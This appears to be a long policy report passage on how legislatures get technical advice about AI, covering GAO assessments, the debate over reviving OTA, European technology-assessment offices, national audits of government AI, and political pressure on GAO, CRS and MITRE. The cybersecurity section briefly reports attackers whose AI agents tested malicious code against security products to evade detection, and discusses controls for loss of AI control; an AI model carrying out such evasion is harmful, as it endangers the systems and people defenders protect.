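These options are mild for the problem GAO found. GAO attributed much of the uncertainty to companies not disclosing information, yet its examples of better reporting were to encourage companies to share information and to note what developers "could" provide. Legally requiring companies to report energy and water use was an obvious alternative. It might have been a bad idea, but readers could have judged it better if GAO had compared its costs with those of voluntary reporting.

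The study was also slow for a topic like generative AI. Senator Markey said on its release that he and Senator Peters had asked for it nearly two years earlier, according to his office's *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (2025). GAO had divided its work on generative AI into a series, and an earlier assessment covered how companies build their models and handle training data. The senators learned mostly that the data they wanted was not publicly available.

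### AI and cybersecurity

The newest assessment, GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), came out on November 20. The team reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a multiday expert meeting.

GAO found that AI makes familiar cyberattacks faster, larger and more precise, and that attackers have begun using AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. In one case GAO cited, from February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. In another, dated June 2026, attackers had AI agents search security research for new techniques and test malicious code against various security products to learn how to avoid detection.

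The two cases need different responses. Stronger passwords and a second login check would probably have stopped much of the February attack, however good the attacker's AI was. The June case is more worrying because the agents were practicing against the defenses. Both accounts come from industry reporting, so, like many case studies in MITRE's ATLAS, they may depend on companies that sell protection.

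Defenders have used older kinds of AI for decades. Generative AI now helps them find flaws in source code and search large amounts of network data. But GAO reported that no widely accepted criteria exist for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defense. This is also a problem for Executive Order 14409, because the government's review of frontier models depends on measuring their cyber capabilities. Experts also told GAO about high costs, a shortage of skilled staff, inconsistent regulation and too little data sharing.

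GAO grouped 16 policy options under four goals:

| Goal | Number of options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fill gaps in guidance and practice | 4 | Make security requirements consistent; apply basic protections better |
| Fill gaps in research | 3 | Expand places to test AI; study how to manage the identities of AI agents |
| Govern AI tools throughout their use | 7 | Require a person's approval for important actions; keep a non-AI backup |
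| Strengthen the workforce | 2 | Train staff in AI; keep up their existing skills |

The third group contains the options most relevant to loss of control. One is to restrict autonomous AI in important functions until someone has certified it. Another is to have a predictable fallback, such as rule-based software or a manual procedure, for when an AI tool fails or behaves in ways its owner did not intend.

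Requiring human approval can prevent an AI tool's mistakes, but it also slows the response to an attack. Suppose a tool detects an intruder in a hospital's network at night. An attack run by agents may spread while the tool waits ten minutes for a technician's approval, but a tool that acts alone may wrongly disconnect equipment that patients need. The best rule probably depends on the action, so that the tool could block one suspicious login on its own but would need approval to shut down a ward. In its options, GAO leaves that choice to policymakers.

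These options are firmer than those of 2025 because several would require or restrict something. But the 16 options are still unranked, so a committee must decide which to try first.

### Does Congress lack technical knowledge?

People who want to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) argue that Congress does not understand technology well enough, that its existing offices do not solve the problem, and that Congress would listen to a new one.

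There is good evidence that Congress is short of knowledge. In 2018 Congress ordered a review by the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that studies how government works. The academy reported in 2019 that committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and hearings had fallen by 63% between the Congress that ended in 1981 and the one that ended in 2017. Members rarely had scientific backgrounds, and their own staff spent more and more time answering voters.

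The gap was visible in September 2026, when a researcher who had left Anthropic warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described members "frantically seeking answers". Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders planned one to pause advanced AI. Analysts could have compared these ideas in an assessment, for example by examining whether a kill switch would work on a model people had already downloaded. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that it "would be a waste" to have staff learn a lot about AI if a proposed select committee could do it for them.

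Moran, writing a week later in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026), was more worried about who fills the gap. He wrote that six of the largest technology companies together employ roughly 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. He argued that OTA had given lawmakers a source of information other than the industry.

A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center challenged part of this argument. It called Congress "one of the most advised bodies in the world" and said the difficulty was absorbing the advice it received. On that view, another office writing long reports would help little unless members also had staff with time to read them. The Belfer Center still favored a new support body for science and technology and more expert staff in members' offices and committees.

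### Do existing offices fill the gap?

Existing offices fill more of the gap left by OTA than its supporters usually acknowledge. Moran's account of a Congress with "very few trustworthy sources" is hard to reconcile with GAO's recent assessments and CRS's 75 products on AI. An older complaint that GAO offered few policy options is also out of date.

The complaint that GAO's habits come from auditing is harder to dismiss. The Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, two groups that want Congress to use technology better, doubted in 2019 that GAO could adapt to questions about values or the distant future. GAO promised that year to develop separate methods for assessments and to make them the main job of some staff. In its 2025 options on generative AI, GAO still seems reluctant to go far beyond the available evidence.

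Speed is a weak argument for a new office. OTA's studies often took 18 months or more, longer than the 8 to 16 months that GAO gave in 2019 for its own. A typical National Academies study also took 18 months, after six to nine months of arranging the contract.

A revived OTA might be better than GAO at getting information. Persons stressed GAO's legal access to agencies' records, including secret ones, but the facts missing from the 2025 assessment belonged to private companies. Under the 1972 law, OTA's board can subpoena documents and witnesses if a majority agrees. Supporters who stress OTA's expertise overlook this power, which may be its most useful for studying AI. Because the board has equal numbers from both parties, at least one member would have to vote with the other side. That would make subpoenas rare, but also hard to dismiss as partisan.

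### Would Congress listen to a new office?

The National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a small office under a science adviser, who would help committees hire experts and look for emerging issues. It did not evaluate reviving OTA, because it thought Congress had chosen GAO for that work. Its review therefore supports improving the existing offices, but it is not evidence that they would do better than a new OTA. CRS commissioned the review on Congress's orders and stood to gain from its advice.

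Michael McCord, a member of the academy's panel, told Congress that reviving OTA would not be a terrible idea, but that Congress had declined to for 25 years. He doubted that an office without broad support could do its job. The record after 1995 supports him. Congress's requests for National Academies studies rose from about 22 per two-year Congress to 59 in 1997–98, then returned to the old level within a few years. If members had badly missed OTA's advice, they would probably have kept asking for a substitute.

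Events in 2026 also suggest that Congress lacked more than advice. A good assessment might have improved the AI bills, but it could not have made the leadership hold a vote. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that House Democrats urged the Speaker to postpone a recess until members had passed AI safeguards. Solender found that Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent.

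Support for reviving OTA extends beyond the left. The free-market R Street Institute called for it in 2018, and the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* made a similar case. Moran's case for revival blames the closure on a conservative movement infuriated by OTA's success. That account is less likely to win the Republican votes that a lasting office needs, and it leaves out the Republicans who tried to save OTA's work.

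In 2019 the House approved $6 million to restart OTA, but the final spending law provided none. In September 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI instead, an idea that Lieu had also raised privately with House Democratic leaders. The committee would give members a place to study AI, but it would need its own analysts or reports from analysts elsewhere.

Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment at its old size would cost more than $33 million a year in 2019 dollars, but Congress could start with much less. In 1995 it also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small agency that studies how agencies work, and in 2009 it restarted that agency with $1.5 million. A similar sum would pay for a director and a few analysts, who could take one AI question from each party and show whether they could answer both before Congress votes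 on them.

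## Parliamentary research services and audit offices outside the United States

Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, but several of the European offices it inspired still operate. They belong to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network, which keeps a shared database of its members' projects and briefs. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Chile are associate members.

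These offices differ in who chooses their questions and whose name appears on their reports, and both affect their independence. Foreign audit offices are more like GAO, and their reports contain much of the strongest evidence on how other governments use AI.

### Who chooses the questions and who signs the answers

In Britain, Parliament's own staff write the studies, through the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). POST mainly supports the select committees of both Houses, which scrutinize the government. According to its *Editorial policy*, its research is impartial and peer-reviewed, and its staff also look for subjects that may soon matter to Parliament. Bennett (2026), in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, adds that POST puts members in touch with experts and answers confidential enquiries. A short conversation with an expert may be more useful than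 another report to legislators who already get more advice than they can absorb.

POST covers science and technology, while the larger House of Commons Library briefs members on any subject. The European Parliament's research service has its own analysts, but the Parliament's technology panel, made up of members, often commissions studies from outside researchers. Outside Europe, analysts at Japan's National Diet Library and South Korea's National Assembly Research Service answer legislators' requests, much as CRS analysts do.

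A rule of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, lets its research committee order technology assessments and give the scientific work to an outside institution with proven expertise. In 1990 a department of the Karlsruhe nuclear research center received a fixed-term contract to set up the Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (TAB). According to TAB's *Technikfolgen abschätzen für Parlament und Gesellschaft*, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology still runs the office as an independent scientific unit, and two partner institutes have helped since 2013.

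TAB is the closest foreign counterpart to an American federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), because both work under contract for one main client. But an FFRDC's client is usually the agency whose programs it studies, while TAB's is a committee with members from every party in parliament. If TAB found that a ministry's AI project was failing, the ministry could not punish it by declining to renew the contract, and the opposition members of the committee would probably welcome the finding.

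The committee decides which questions TAB studies. On June 24, 2026, it approved TAB's program for 2026/27, which includes new projects on AI. Its chair, Karl Lauterbach, had begun collecting topics in the spring, and TAB reports that all parliamentary groups and the specialist committees made proposals. TAB also meets regularly with a group of members who follow its work (TAB 2026). These meetings help keep the studies useful, but they also give politicians a chance to influence a study before it appears.

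Austria's parliament also buys its advice from outside. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' technology assessment institute, ITA, monitors future topics for it together with the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB. *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Fischer, Frey and colleagues, 2026) was written by researchers from both institutes. Sharing specialists saves a small country money, but if the Karlsruhe researchers overlook a danger, the Austrian and German parliaments may both miss it.

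In France, legislators write the reports themselves. The parliamentary office for assessing science and technology, OPECST, consists of deputies from the National Assembly and senators. The leadership of either house or a committee can ask it for a study. In September 2025, for example, the chair of the Assembly's economic affairs committee asked it to study the risks of a pesticide, and a deputy and a senator presented the draft to their colleagues the following April (minutes in OPECST, 2026).

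The Dutch Rathenau Institute has the most freedom of these bodies. It is publicly funded but may choose its own topics. It consults the public as well as experts.

| Design | Example | Who chooses the questions | Who signs the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's staff | POST, United Kingdom | POST, with committees' needs in mind | The staff |
| Outside institute under contract | TAB, Germany | The research committee, from proposals by party groups and other committees | The institute's researchers |
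| Legislators | OPECST, France | The leadership of either house, or a committee | Deputies and senators |
| Independent public institute | Rathenau Institute, Netherlands | The institute | The institute's researchers |

An institute that picks its own topics is the most likely to study a danger before any politician asks about it, which could matter a great deal for loss of control of AI. But there may be no politician waiting for its findings. Politicians sign OPECST's reports, so they can argue for the findings in the chamber and put them into bills. They also have to defend the reports to party colleagues and voters, and may soften them for that reason. The German design looks like the best compromise for a question as technical and contentious as loss of control, since scientists sign the reports and every party can propose topics.

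### What these offices have written about AI

The leadership of both houses jointly requested OPECST's main work on AI, a procedure that the office's president, Senator Stéphane Piednoir, called rare when the office examined the draft (OPECST, 2024). The report's three authors came from rival parties: Alexandre Sabatou is a deputy for the far-right National Rally, Senator Patrick Chaize belongs to the center-right Republicans, and Senator Corinne Narassiguin is a Socialist. This makes the report hard to dismiss as partisan, though the three may have agreed partly by leaving out what divides them.

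OPECST's *ChatGPT, et après ?* (2024), the summary of that report, reviews AI and its prospects. It opens by describing AI as a specter that feeds both irrational fears and excessive expectations. It argues that AI was still spreading fairly slowly and that specialists knew its outlines quite well, but that it was becoming a political matter that needed democratic control.

"Irrational" is a strong word to open an assessment with, because readers would want the assessment to examine whether the fears are irrational. Later developments have also weakened the remark about specialists. The program for OPECST's public hearing on the direction of AI, *Où va l'IA ?* (April 2, 2026), noted that the performance of large language models had multiplied since 2024. According to the minutes, published under the same title, Piednoir told the hearing that the advances were "extraordinary" and sometimes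 made one dizzy.

The French parliament kept using the report. Two of its authors, Sabatou and Narassiguin, were still following the subject and presented the conclusions of the hearing to their colleagues four weeks later. A later Assemblée nationale paper on AI's carbon footprint refers readers to the 2024 report for a detailed account of the technology. This influence is modest, but easier to trace than that of most briefings.

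POST has published shorter briefs on narrower AI subjects. *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* (2025) covers how British workplaces use AI and how it affects job opportunities and working conditions. *Artificial intelligence for cyber resilience* (2026) covers how AI can help protect critical services and what difficulties new cyber threats create. A select committee member could use either brief to prepare questions for a minister.

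In May 2026 the Austrian parliament received a six-page paper on a similar subject, ITA's *KI und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). It covers the difficulty of getting a first job and deskilling, in which people lose abilities because a machine does the work. ITA's researchers caution that forecasts of AI's effect on employment rest on uncertain methods, but report that analysts currently see risks for skilled service work in particular. The British and Austrian papers on work are useful partly because they reach legislators before governments have good employment figures, but legislators therefore have to act on them with less confidence than they would on an audit.

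TAB's recent subjects include deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, voices and videos made with AI. Its March 2026 report describes the technology, its effects on society and the legal problems, and sets out options for politicians, businesses and civil society (TAB's *Digital society and economy* has a summary). As with GAO's policy options, no particular person or body has to respond. In April, *HR analytics in public administration* (de Saussure, Hungerland and colleagues, 2026) examined software that analyzes data about government employees and what its responsible use would require. That question suits a parliament because parliaments oversee the ministries that would buy the software.

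TAB also does work that nobody has requested. Its latest activity report, TAB (2026), includes horizon scanning for early signs of new technologies and a "resilience radar" for risks to whole systems. A German study of loss of control could naturally start in either.

Judging by their titles and stated questions, none of these briefs from 2025 and 2026 has loss of control as its main subject. POST's work on cyber resilience is probably the nearest to frontier models, because governments test such models for their ability to attack computers. The choice of topics is reasonable, since voters ask their representatives about jobs and fake videos, and a short brief can usefully cover either. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models, but it is part of the executive, so a committee that wants to question the government's account of the danger still needs its own advice.

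### Dutch auditors test nine algorithms, then count 433 systems

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending, began examining algorithms before ChatGPT existed. The subject was sensitive because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring system. The scandal brought down the cabinet in January 2021.

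The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) reported that auditors could analyze the algorithms they examined, which "were not black boxes". This weakened the common excuse that such systems are too complicated to check. The auditors warned that biased data could lead to discrimination and that agencies could become dependent on outside suppliers. They recommended clear definitions, quality requirements and continuous monitoring.

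The Dutch government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote one in 2021 in consultation with many government organizations. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) describes how the court then used the list to test nine algorithms at nine organizations. Some of the algorithms were simple tools, such as one that sends traffic fines to the right address, while others made decisions.

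The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) found that three of the nine algorithms met all the requirements, which shows that agencies can meet the standard. The other six exposed the government to risks including poor control over the algorithm's performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorized access. The auditors chose the nine by risk, so the results do not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms were deficient. The minister responsible for digital policy immediately promised to work with the organizations on the shortcomings and to report to parliament, if possible before the summer.

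The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covers 433 AI systems that 70 organizations reported using or having used. Of these, 167 were experiments and 141 had ended, which leaves about 125 in regular use. NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024) gave a similar figure. The police had the most systems, 23, followed by the employee insurance agency with 10.

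For more than half of the systems, the organizations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. They did not know whether 35% of the systems in use, or roughly 43, were meeting expectations, in some cases because they had not set a goal in advance. They said 82 of the 141 systems they had abandoned had worked as well as expected or better, but had ended for other reasons, such as a lack of staff to develop them further. That figure deserves some doubt, because people may remember abandoned projects favorably.

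Only 5% of the systems, about 22, appeared in the public Algorithm Register. Many of the unregistered systems were experiments or had been discontinued, but at least 100 or so were in regular use.

The auditors also found that organizations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The European Union's AI law sets extra conditions for high-risk systems, and the organization using a system makes the first judgment about its risk. Most organizations classified most of their systems as "minimal risk". Many of these classifications were probably right, since about two-thirds of the systems mainly supported internal work such as turning speech into text. A useful third study would reclassify a random sample to estimate how many were wrong.

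### Britain's survey and its slow plan for auditing AI

In Britain, the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) is based largely on a survey of departments and other public bodies in autumn 2023. Of the 87 that answered, 32 had deployed AI, in 74 uses, and another 37% were testing or planning it. The auditors left out AI built into existing tools, such as spam filters, and staff's own use of public chatbots, so government used more AI than these figures show.

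Of the 87 bodies, 32 had deployed AI, but only 26 (about 30%) had risk and quality checks that explicitly covered it. At least six were therefore using AI without such checks, and probably more, because some of the 26 may have prepared the checks before deploying anything. Twenty-four of the 32 users always or usually had a named person responsible for each use, but only 15 always or usually identified a use at the level of the whole organization before it began.

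The auditors were most critical of the center of government. Officials had estimated that AI could automate almost a third of civil service tasks but had not worked out whether that was feasible or what it would cost. The Cabinet Office and the technology ministry shared responsibility for AI, and the draft strategy for adopting it in the public sector did not say which was in charge. The auditors recommended a realistic plan with published measures of progress. After the July 2024 election, the new government moved the main digital teams into the technology ministry. This addressed the confusion over who was in charge, but the audit may not have prompted the move, since new governments often reorganize departments for their own reasons.

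By May 2026 the UK's National Audit Office (NAO) was advising public bodies on AI. In *AI only works well if the foundations are strong* (2026), Yvonne Gallagher wrote that AI was "becoming part of normal business" while many organizations were still struggling with outdated systems. The NAO's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) is for the committees that oversee risk in public bodies. Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies* highlights a warning that time saved by AI may not become savings for the whole organization. For instance, if a tool saves every caseworker 20 minutes a day, the department spends no less per case unless it handles more cases or employs fewer people.

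The auditors' own ability to examine AI is growing slowly, even though Gallagher already calls the technology normal business. According to the National Audit Office's *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, the office has only a small number of case studies and expects to embed AI in its priority audits between 2027 and 2029. The strategy schedules routine auditing of AI for 2030–2035, although its list of planned actions gives "2028-29 and beyond" for that stage.

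The National Audit Office plans an "influence strategy" to engage the government on investing in and using AI, and one of its measures of success is greater influence on the government's adoption of AI-enabled services. This could conflict with the office's role as an auditor. Auditors should point out missed opportunities as well as waste, but an office that has encouraged a department to adopt a system may find it harder to conclude later that the department should not have bought it. Measuring success by problems found and corrected would avoid this conflict.

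### Three Australian audits

Australian auditors examined individual agencies in more detail. In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office published an audit of AI at the Australian Taxation Office, which had 43 AI models of its own in operation in May 2024. The tax office's uses of AI include looking for taxpayers who may not be complying, so mistakes can affect people who have done nothing wrong.

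The tax office had its own rules on data ethics, but 74% of its models had no completed ethics assessment. The auditors looked more closely at the 14 models it had built and deployed since July 2023 and found no evidence of continuing checks on their performance. The tax office had mostly defined the problem each model was meant to solve, but its practices for testing and approving models varied. The auditors called the arrangements "partly effective" and made seven recommendations, all of which the tax office accepted. It planned to introduce monitoring for all its models by December 2026.

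Because the assessments were missing, the tax office could not show that the models were fair. This is a serious problem for an agency with power over people's money, although it does not prove that the models were unfair. The auditors examined governance first, and the Auditor-General wrote that her office needed investment in skills to "test more deeply how AI tools operate in practice".

The Australian National Audit Office then examined four AI tools that help patent examiners at IP Australia, the country's patent office. This 2026 audit was its first against the government's new technical standard for AI, and the result was better. The office judged the use of AI "largely effective", partly because IP Australia had introduced its tools gradually since 2018, starting with lower-risk work. However, IP Australia had carried out many of the risk assessments only after the tools were in use,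 and it had little data on how much the tools helped.

The third audit, published on September 21, 2026, covered the health department's efforts to detect fraud and incorrect claims by doctors and other providers under Medicare, the public health insurance program. One of the department's six detection models used AI. Between July 2024 and December 2025, it helped identify eight potential cases worth an estimated 5.2 million Australian dollars in total. The department then replaced it with ordinary statistics because staff could not keep up with the signals that needed checking by hand.

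A detector is useful only to the extent that staff can follow up what it flags. But the decision to drop the model was poorly supported. The Australian National Audit Office found that nobody had compared the costs and benefits of dropping it. The eight cases, which were unproven, had an estimated average value of about $650,000. In 2024–25, the department claimed around $53.5 million in debt from some 7,500 confirmed cases, or about $7,100 each. Comparing estimates with claimed debts is rough, but it suggests that the model may have been finding unusually large cases.

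The audit also covered AI that the department does not control. Providers can buy software that suggests what to bill, and the agency that pays the claims had expressed concern about providers using AI to test whether a patient qualifies for several payments. The department had not yet systematically assessed these risks, which a list of the government's own AI systems would not include.

The department declined to hand over some information voluntarily, citing privacy and secrecy laws and other obligations. On November 28, 2025, the Auditor-General issued a formal notice under the law that governs her office, and the department complied. A parliamentary research service could have requested the same information but usually could not have compelled the department to provide it.

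### What the Australian parliament did, and what agencies still cannot list

The Australian audits are unusually clear evidence that auditors can affect a legislature's agenda. According to ADM+S, an Australian research center on automated decisions, the parliament's public accounts committee opened an inquiry in September 2024 because audits of agencies' accounts had revealed a sharp rise in AI use. Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, followed in February 2025. The recommendations published by the Parliament of Australia raise the possibility of mandatory rules for AI across the federal government, a ban on using it for surveillance of public servants, and clear limits on its role in decisions.

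The government has been slower to act, and by August 2026, 18 months after the committee's report, it had still not replied. A separate Senate committee, which called in November 2024 for a law on high-risk uses of AI, waited 17 months for a reply. AI use kept spreading in the meantime, and 87% of the 175 federal agencies in a late 2025 survey by the National Archives of Australia used it, according to IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work*.

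State auditors have found similar gaps. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that all ten agencies the New South Wales auditors examined in 2026 keep a register of their AI use, but only four record the AI they have formally assessed. The federal auditors list a possible audit of the tax office's data governance but have not committed to one.

### How far the audits agree

| Audit | What it covered | Main source of the facts | Main result |
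|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2022 | 9 algorithms, chosen by risk | Auditors' tests against a standard | 6 missed at least one basic requirement |
| Netherlands, 2024 | 433 systems at 70 organizations | The organizations' answers | Risks not weighed for more than half |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 87 public bodies | The bodies' answers | 30% had checks that covered AI risks |
| Australia, 2025 | 43 models at the tax office | The agency's records | 74% had no completed ethics assessment |
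| Australia, 2026 | 4 tools at the patent office | The agency's records | Largely effective, but weak on measuring benefits |
| Australia, 2026 | AI and health claims | The agency's records | 8 potential cases, then the agency dropped the model |

The percentages measure different things, so they cannot show which country manages AI best. The British figure covers organizations, including many that had no AI to check. The Dutch figure for 2024 covers systems across the government, some of them experiments or already finished, and the Australian figure covers working models at a single agency. The Australian tax office may look worst only because auditors read its files, while the British bodies described themselves.

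The audits agree that agencies were better at starting AI projects than at finding out afterward how well they worked. Dutch organizations could not tell whether a third of their systems in use met expectations, the Australian tax office did not monitor its new models, and even the successful patent office could not measure much of the benefit. GAO found incomplete records in American agencies too. This shared finding is more convincing than any of the percentages because auditors in different countries reached it with different methods.

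None of these audits tests, or was designed to test, whether a government could stop a frontier model that acted against its wishes. The British auditors expressly left out regulation of AI in the wider economy. The audits come closest when they check basic controls, such as whether an agency knows which systems are running and has named someone responsible for each. An agency without these controls would be slow to notice a misbehaving AI agent and switch it off.

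Government AI systems are also becoming harder to audit. Dutch auditors could inspect the algorithms they chose in 2021, and the Australian tax office built its 43 models itself. But by April 2026, most of the AI uses registered at the Australian health department involved Microsoft's Copilot, a commercial assistant. Auditors can examine its underlying model only if the supplier lets them.

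## Budget cuts, dismissals and cancelled contracts since 2025

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has cancelled contracts with MITRE, fired the Librarian of Congress, whose library houses the Congressional Research Service (CRS), and disputed rulings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In Britain, a Labour minister told the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI institute, to concentrate on defense. These events tested the formal independence that all four bodies had to some degree.

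Elected officials are entitled to make many of these cuts. A government may decide that it no longer needs a study, that a center costs too much, or that research money should go to defense. Cuts made for those reasons can hurt research badly without making it less honest. But when analysts see colleagues lose funding or jobs over an unwelcome conclusion, they have a reason to soften their own.

Officials seldom admit to punishing an organization for its findings, so outsiders have to rely on clues, such as whether similar organizations were treated the same way, whether the action followed a particular report, and whether it saved any money.

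### MITRE's contracts and its list of software flaws

A center's agreement with its sponsor can run for five years, but agencies can still end individual projects. Between late January and March 24, 2025, seven federal offices ended 11 contracts with MITRE, as JoJack (2025) reported in *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees*. The offices included the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Internal Revenue Service and the Social Security Administration. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting office, claimed to have saved $28.5 million. In early April, MITRE told the state of Virginia that it would lay off 442 people by June 3, or 4.9% of its staff, according to FFXnow's *Federal contractors in Tysons, Reston to lay off workers*.

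The cancelled contracts look too small to explain the layoffs. They amount to a little over 1% of the $2.4 billion that MITRE's six centers spend in a year. Employing 442 people would cost about $150 million a year at the 2018 rate for defense study centers, roughly $340,000 per staff year. DOGE's figures contained many errors, so the true loss may have been different, but MITRE was probably also cutting staff because it expected to lose more work. It had about 8,000 staff by September, according to Virginia Business' *Government Contractors* (2025), down from the 9,400 that FFXnow had reported in April.

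This looks like pressure over costs. Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025) counted 13 contractors in Virginia and Maryland that were laying off a total of 2,425 people, so MITRE was one of many. The administration also had reasonable grounds to review the federally funded centers. Legis1, a political data service, pointed out that a 2026 CRS study of the centers documents weak oversight and work outside their original missions. But ending 11 contracts in two months is a crude way to review them.

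MITRE did not protest, and described the layoffs as part of a continuous review of its "costs, value and technical capabilities". It said it wanted to be well placed to serve the government. MITRE depends on federal customers and has little to gain from a public quarrel with them. Mark Peters, its chief executive since September 2024, kept his post, and in an announcement by MITRE (2026) he still called it a "trusted partner" to agencies.

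Funding for CVE, MITRE's public list of software flaws, nearly ran out in the same month as the layoff notice. In response, a group of CVE board members announced a nonprofit foundation to take over the list. Virginia Business quoted them as saying they had already spent a year planning it, so their worry about relying on one government contract began before the Trump administration's cuts.

### GAO and the money the White House withheld

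GAO has much stronger legal protection. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress, through impeachment or a joint resolution for cause. When the post falls vacant, a commission of ten legislators from both parties recommends at least three candidates to the president, whose nominee needs the Senate's approval. Every president to fill the post under this process has chosen from the commission's list, according to *The changing of GAO's guard*, an article by the government ethics group CREW.

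The law leaves two openings. Congress votes on GAO's money every year, and even a 15-year term ends.

GAO's dispute with the White House was about spending, not AI. Under a 1974 law, a president may not simply withhold, or "impound", money that Congress has approved. GAO has repeatedly found that the administration broke this law, and in September 2026 it ruled that Trump's cancellation of $810 million was illegal. Russ Vought, the White House budget director, responded that GAO had become "hyper partisan" (Krawzak 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). The administration also maintains that GAO has no authority over the executive branch because it belongs to Congress. That objection would apply whatever GAO's auditors concluded, whereas Vought's charge of partisanship was an attack on their conclusions.

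In May 2026 the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee advanced a bill to cut GAO's budget by 25%. The bill would also have stopped the comptroller general from suing over withheld money unless Congress specifically authorized it, according to Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*. The ban on lawsuits is better evidence than the budget cut that GAO's rulings were the target, because supporters could defend the cut as a way to save money, while the ban would have saved almost nothing.

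The ban would also have mattered a great deal in practice, because a 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested that GAO may be the only body entitled to sue over violations of the 1974 law (Rosenberg, 2026, *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*). GAO has not used this power, although members of both parties have urged it to.

The Senate refused to make deep cuts in either of the last two budget years. GAO's acting head asked for $860 million for fiscal year 2027, which MeriTalk reported was 5.9% above the amount enacted for 2026. That puts the 2026 figure at about $812 million.

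| Budget | GAO funding |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2026, enacted | About $812 million |
| Fiscal year 2027, House committee bill (May 2026) | About $610 million |
| Fiscal year 2027, Senate Republicans' draft (November 2026) | $860 million |
| Fiscal year 2027, bill agreed by both chambers' appropriators (December 8, 2026) | $861 million |

The last of these was still a bill when the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) announced it, three days before stopgap funding was due to expire. The bill would fund Congress's own agencies for the full year. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), most of the executive branch, including many agencies that hire MITRE, would get only another stopgap, until March 19, 2027.

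### Who will lead GAO until 2041

Gene Dodaro served his full term as comptroller general, which ended on December 29, 2025. The handover went smoothly because the law requires an acting head to come from within GAO. Orice Williams Brown, who had worked there for more than 30 years, took over the next day and still holds the post.

In January 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that wants GAO reformed, urged Republican senators to make appointing a permanent successor a priority. Its article, *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* (2026), noted that the law required the commission to recommend candidates first. In November, after Republicans had lost the midterm elections, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy for management, without the commission's recommendation. A Senate committee aide cited in Heckman's *Trump's GAO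 pick was a done deal before Congress got a say* (2026) said the nomination had bypassed the bipartisan process.

Ueland has relevant experience, including four years as the Senate Budget Committee's Republican staff director. He told senators that he was not "a plant" and had hardly discussed his interest in the job with Vought (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026). He may be sincere, and with a 15-year term he would not need any president's favor. But he would start by ruling on spending decisions made by the office he had just left. GAO has also made AI recommendations to that office.

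A Senate committee had approved Ueland, Trump's pick for the GAO, by December 1. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, then kept him out of a group vote with other nominees, so the Senate would have to vote on him separately (Heckman 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*). John Curtis, another Republican, worried that the choice was too partisan for such a long appointment. The push to confirm Ueland is hurried because Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

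The commission failed as a protection because Republican leaders could skip it, even though its role was written into law. The only remaining check was whether enough senators objected. The December spending bill would not change how the comptroller general is chosen.

### The Librarian's dismissal and the questions in CRS's files

CRS has no comparable protection. The Librarian of Congress chooses its director, and the president appoints the Librarian for ten years. On May 8, 2025, a White House aide fired the Librarian, Carla Hayden, by email, about a year before her term was due to end. The email, which CBS News quoted in *Trump fires longtime Librarian of Congress Carla Hayden*, gave no reason.

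Hours earlier, a conservative group called the American Accountability Foundation had attacked Hayden as "woke" and "anti-Trump". This suggests that she was dismissed more for her perceived politics than for anything CRS had written. The dismissal did not save much money. A newsletter that beSpacific reposted under the title *Congress's Librarian, Fired by the President* conceded that the law may have allowed it. Even so, the dismissal broke with the long practice of letting Congress run its own institutions.

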